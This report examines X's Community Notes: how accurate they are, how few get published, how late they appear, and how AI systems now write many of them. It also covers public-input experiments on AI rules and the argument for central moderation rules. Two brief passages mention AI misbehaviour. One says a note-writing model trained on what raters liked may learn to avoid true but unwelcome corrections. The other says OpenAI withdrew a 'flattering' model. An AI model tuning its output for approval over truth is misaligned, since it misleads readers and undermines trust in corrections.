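The notes that X shows are mostly good. In a 2024 study, medical professionals checked a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97 or 98 per cent of them accurate (two later papers report the figure differently). The figure may be lower for subjects with fewer reliable sources. For more recent notes, Laprevotte used ratings from people X had asked at random, rather than from people who chose to rate. About 91 per cent of their ratings of published notes were favourable, counting only verdicts of "helpful" or "not helpful". These ratings measure whether people found the notes useful, which is not quite the same as whether the notes were true.

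Most Community Notes never appear. X had shown 91,670 (10.7 per cent) of the 857,256 notes that volunteers and AI systems wrote between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026) cites a figure of 8.3 per cent for the four years to January 2025. Meta, which built its own system from X's published code, reported about 6 per cent in September 2025. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that X's share had been broadly falling since May 2024 and warned that writers might give up if nobody saw their work. X's more recent 10.7 per cent suggests the decline has not continued, although AI systems now write many of the notes.

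Many notes are wrong, unnecessary or duplicates, so a low share is not in itself a failure. Better evidence comes from a study cited by the Oversight Board, which found that 74 per cent of misleading posts with an accurate note waiting never had one published. According to Laprevotte, a likely reason is that people stop looking at notes before they have enough ratings. Among some 530,000 unpublished notes that met the main formula's other conditions, a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Of the notes in that third that had been waiting at least 180 days, 44 per cent had received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

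Notes also tend to come late. The average delay after the original post was 26 hours in one study and 65.7 hours in another. By the time a note appears, a post has typically had about 80 per cent of its likes, reposts and replies. A note still cuts further reposting by roughly half, but there may be little reposting left to prevent. Professional fact-checkers are not necessarily quicker. During the 2022 American midterm elections, they typically published four days after a false story first appeared.

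The delay matters most in an emergency. During the riots that followed the Southport murders in England in 2024, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note. The accounts got more than 430 million views.

X could publish notes sooner by accepting weaker evidence, but that would help people who want to cheat. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. Applied to past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, and the notes that X did publish would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier. One established account trying to suppress a note would have succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time, down from 24.4 per cent. But five accounts working together could have got 17.7 per cent of their chosen notes published, compared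 with 4 per cent under the present system.

Laprevotte could work this out because X publishes its code and ratings. X's staff still choose the threshold of 0.40, so a central team sets the rule for combining everyone's opinions. But unlike with most moderation rules, an outsider can rerun the system, find notes that it may have wrongly held back and test a replacement without asking permission.

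### When the note-writer is an AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes. The largest of these systems belongs to SpaceXAI, whose staff run Community Notes and describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, that system wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those X showed. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

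AI has increased the supply of notes. X showed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. When the company's AI and another writer both proposed a note for the same post, the AI proposed its note first 60 per cent of the time. Its notes took up only 22 per cent of all ratings, partly because a second model deletes those that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after three ratings.

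But raters can approve only the notes proposed to them. No human had proposed a note on 42 per cent of the posts with a published one. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's version, though some may not have had time to write another. The company trained one of its writing models on what raters had liked before, so the model may learn to avoid true but unwelcome corrections. The Oversight Board worries that AI writers with overlapping training data will make notes more alike and crowd out minority views. People still wrote all the proposed notes on 30 per cent of the posts with a published one, often on fast-moving subjects.

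Meta told the Board that it does not plan to let AI systems submit notes, though its contributors may use AI to help write them.

### Agreement can reflect a shared prejudice

Bridging protects against a majority on one side of a familiar argument, but it offers less protection to a group that both sides dislike. Suppose a country's two main parties disagree about taxes, but most of their supporters distrust the same religious minority, which makes up 4 per cent of raters. A misleading note about the minority could get helpful ratings from supporters of both parties. The algorithm would treat this as agreement across a divide and publish the note, because the minority has too few raters to prevent it.

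The Oversight Board considers this risk plausible. A group of South Asian organisations gave the Board some evidence of such a pattern on X in India, where religion, caste, language and ethnicity divide people in overlapping ways. X's main formula has only one scale of viewpoints, which represents whatever best explains past ratings. That might be a rivalry between football fans rather than the division that leads to violence. Experts told the Board that an algorithm could take several divisions into account at once.

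Requiring agreement also leaves gaps on the most disputed subjects. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, says that bridging may neglect checkable but disputed claims. One group told the Oversight Board that about half of notes concerned lighter news, while well-sourced notes on political events often went unpublished. This is a weakness in a system that many people see as a replacement for fact-checkers, although X may reasonably prefer no note to one that half its users distrust.

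Meta has kept central rules alongside its notes. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, explains that the company still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. A note brings no penalty and does not reduce a post's reach. Meta also decides which countries get notes. It accepted part of the Board's advice on that choice and promised to update the Board on its criteria.

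### Asking the public about AI rules

In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), they recruited a demographically representative group of a thousand Americans to draft principles for a language model. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's standard principles, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its overall performance as equal or better.

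A thousand members of the public could therefore write usable rules, but it is less clear whether those rules were fair to all of them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that principles with majority support would also govern those who voted against them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that the process does not formally guarantee how it treats different groups, and recommends borrowing from multi-winner voting, the theory of how to elect a committee.

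Suppose 600 of 1,000 people support one set of ten principles, the other 400 support a different set, and the constitution has room for ten. If the principles with the most votes win, the majority chooses all ten. A proportional method would give the majority six and the minority four. That is fairer to the minority, but it could put conflicting principles into one document. Zhang and colleagues found that contradictions in OpenAI's rules left models with no answer that satisfied every rule.

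The experiment had little effect on the product. Anthropic added one principle from it, on respect for people with disabilities, to Claude 3's constitution. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored public input without meaningfully adopting it. It also lists difficulties in similar experiments funded by OpenAI: opinions shifted often, the participants were not typical of the public, and their views on polarising subjects were hard to combine.

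OpenAI tried a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, read requests on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Where the two rankings differed most, researchers and AI models tried to work out what change to its rules would bring them closer.

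| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 people, representative of Americans | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
| What they did | Proposed principles and voted on them | Ranked answers to between 5 and 20 requests |
| How the company combined their views | It built a constitution from widely supported principles | Staff and AI models inferred rule changes from the rankings |
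| What changed | One experimental model, and later one principle for Claude | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Who had the final say | Anthropic | OpenAI |

People agreed with the AI's reading of the Model Spec about 80 per cent of the time, though guessing would produce 50 per cent if the figure counts pairs of answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have brought its answers closer to the public's than the Model Spec alone would have.

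Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules to allow political content for a broad or unspecified audience. OpenAI did not accept two other popular requests: political messages tailored to particular people, because it feared large-scale political targeting, and erotica for consenting adults, because it wanted more research.

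Those decisions may be sound, since someone comparing four answers to one request has no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. But they also show how limited the public's influence was. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes that affected rules with a high authority level, and it did not go back and ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant.

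OpenAI's method was also poorly suited to finding blind spots, because staff chose the requests in advance. If nobody at OpenAI had thought of a problem, participants were unlikely to see a request that revealed it. Anthropic's participants could raise any subject, but only in general terms and without seeing how a model would apply their principle. A company could combine the two methods by letting people propose both rules and requests to test them. A thousand participants would still often include nobody from a very small group, so the company would have to recruit from such groups deliberately.

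Later work has focused on people's reasons. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers published a dataset that pairs contested requests with written criteria drawn from the crowd (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). Others can use the criteria to see why people preferred an answer. The criteria also predicted rankings that the researchers had held back. The dataset makes disagreements easier to examine, but it gives participants no power over the Model Spec.

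*Living constitutions* (2026) would move that power to a public body. It proposes that countries with their own publicly backed AI models draft a constitution with citizens, test it, and keep revising it. A democratic government would have a clearer mandate than a company, and voters could remove it. But the government would also be a single rule-setter for the whole country, and may be tempted to write rules that protect it from criticism. The proposal is too new to have produced evidence.

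### The case for central rules

The need for expertise is a good reason to keep some rules central. A crowd cannot easily judge which detail in an answer about viruses would help someone build a weapon, and a company could not safely show it the evidence. For ordinary factual disputes, though, Laprevotte cites studies in which small, politically balanced crowds matched professional fact-checkers. But crowds still rely on professionals, since fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes cite most. Specialists can also agree on a bad rule or fail to repair it, as Meta's did with "shaheed".

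Another argument for central rules is consistency. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh accept that fixed categories make enforcement easier and more uniform. People who use many services would also rather not learn a different definition of harassment for each. Consistency across services makes it harder for banned users to move to a laxer one, as Islamic State supporters did when Telegram removed them. But a single set of rules does not guarantee equal treatment when platforms have few moderators in some languages and classifiers can make arbitrary decisions.

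A central rule-setter can fix an error for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering model within days. On Mastodon, thousands of server owners would each have to install an update or block an offending server, and some never would. But a central company has to notice the error and want to fix it, and Arabic speakers waited more than four years for Meta to do so.

The hardest objection to answer is that spreading out rule-setting may leave minorities unprotected from hostile neighbours. Roma in Slovakia might get little protection from rules written by local majorities, and bridging could fail them if both political sides shared the same prejudice. A central ban on hate speech at least gives them a standard to cite, as the Slovak group digiQ did in its appeals, but the platforms had left up many clear violations. Central rules protect a minority only if someone who understands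 its language enforces them, and they can also harm a minority directly, as the rule on "shaheed" did.

None of these arguments requires one body to write every rule. A platform can ban child abuse images, threats and racist abuse everywhere, let communities decide about jokes, and let individuals hide pictures of food. Reddit and Bluesky already work roughly like this. Most disputes are about which rules should apply everywhere, and on both services the company decides that.

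### Comparisons on the same harm

The closest comparisons between central and distributed systems come from research on misinformation. Laprevotte cites a study in which volunteers and professionals judged the same claims and agreed far more often than they disagreed. Miller and colleagues cite another in which community notes were faster but often built on earlier professional work. In these studies, both groups were answering much the same question about what is misleading, so the results do not show whether users write better rules than a policy team does.

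Meta may have the data for a fuller comparison. In January 2025 it announced that notes would replace professional fact-checking in the United States, but it kept using fact-checkers in other countries. Researchers could compare how far similar false claims spread before anyone corrected them, how many corrections were wrong, and which groups waited longest for corrections. They would have to allow for differences between countries, and for the fact that a fact-checker's rating, unlike a note, can reduce a post's reach.

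Meta did not ask the Oversight Board to compare the two systems, and gave it only summary figures, in confidence. Meta says it plans to publish data as detailed as X's, including the text of each note and its ratings. Outsiders could then study the notes, but to compare them with fact-checking they would also need records of what the fact-checkers reviewed, how long each review took and what happened to the posts afterwards.
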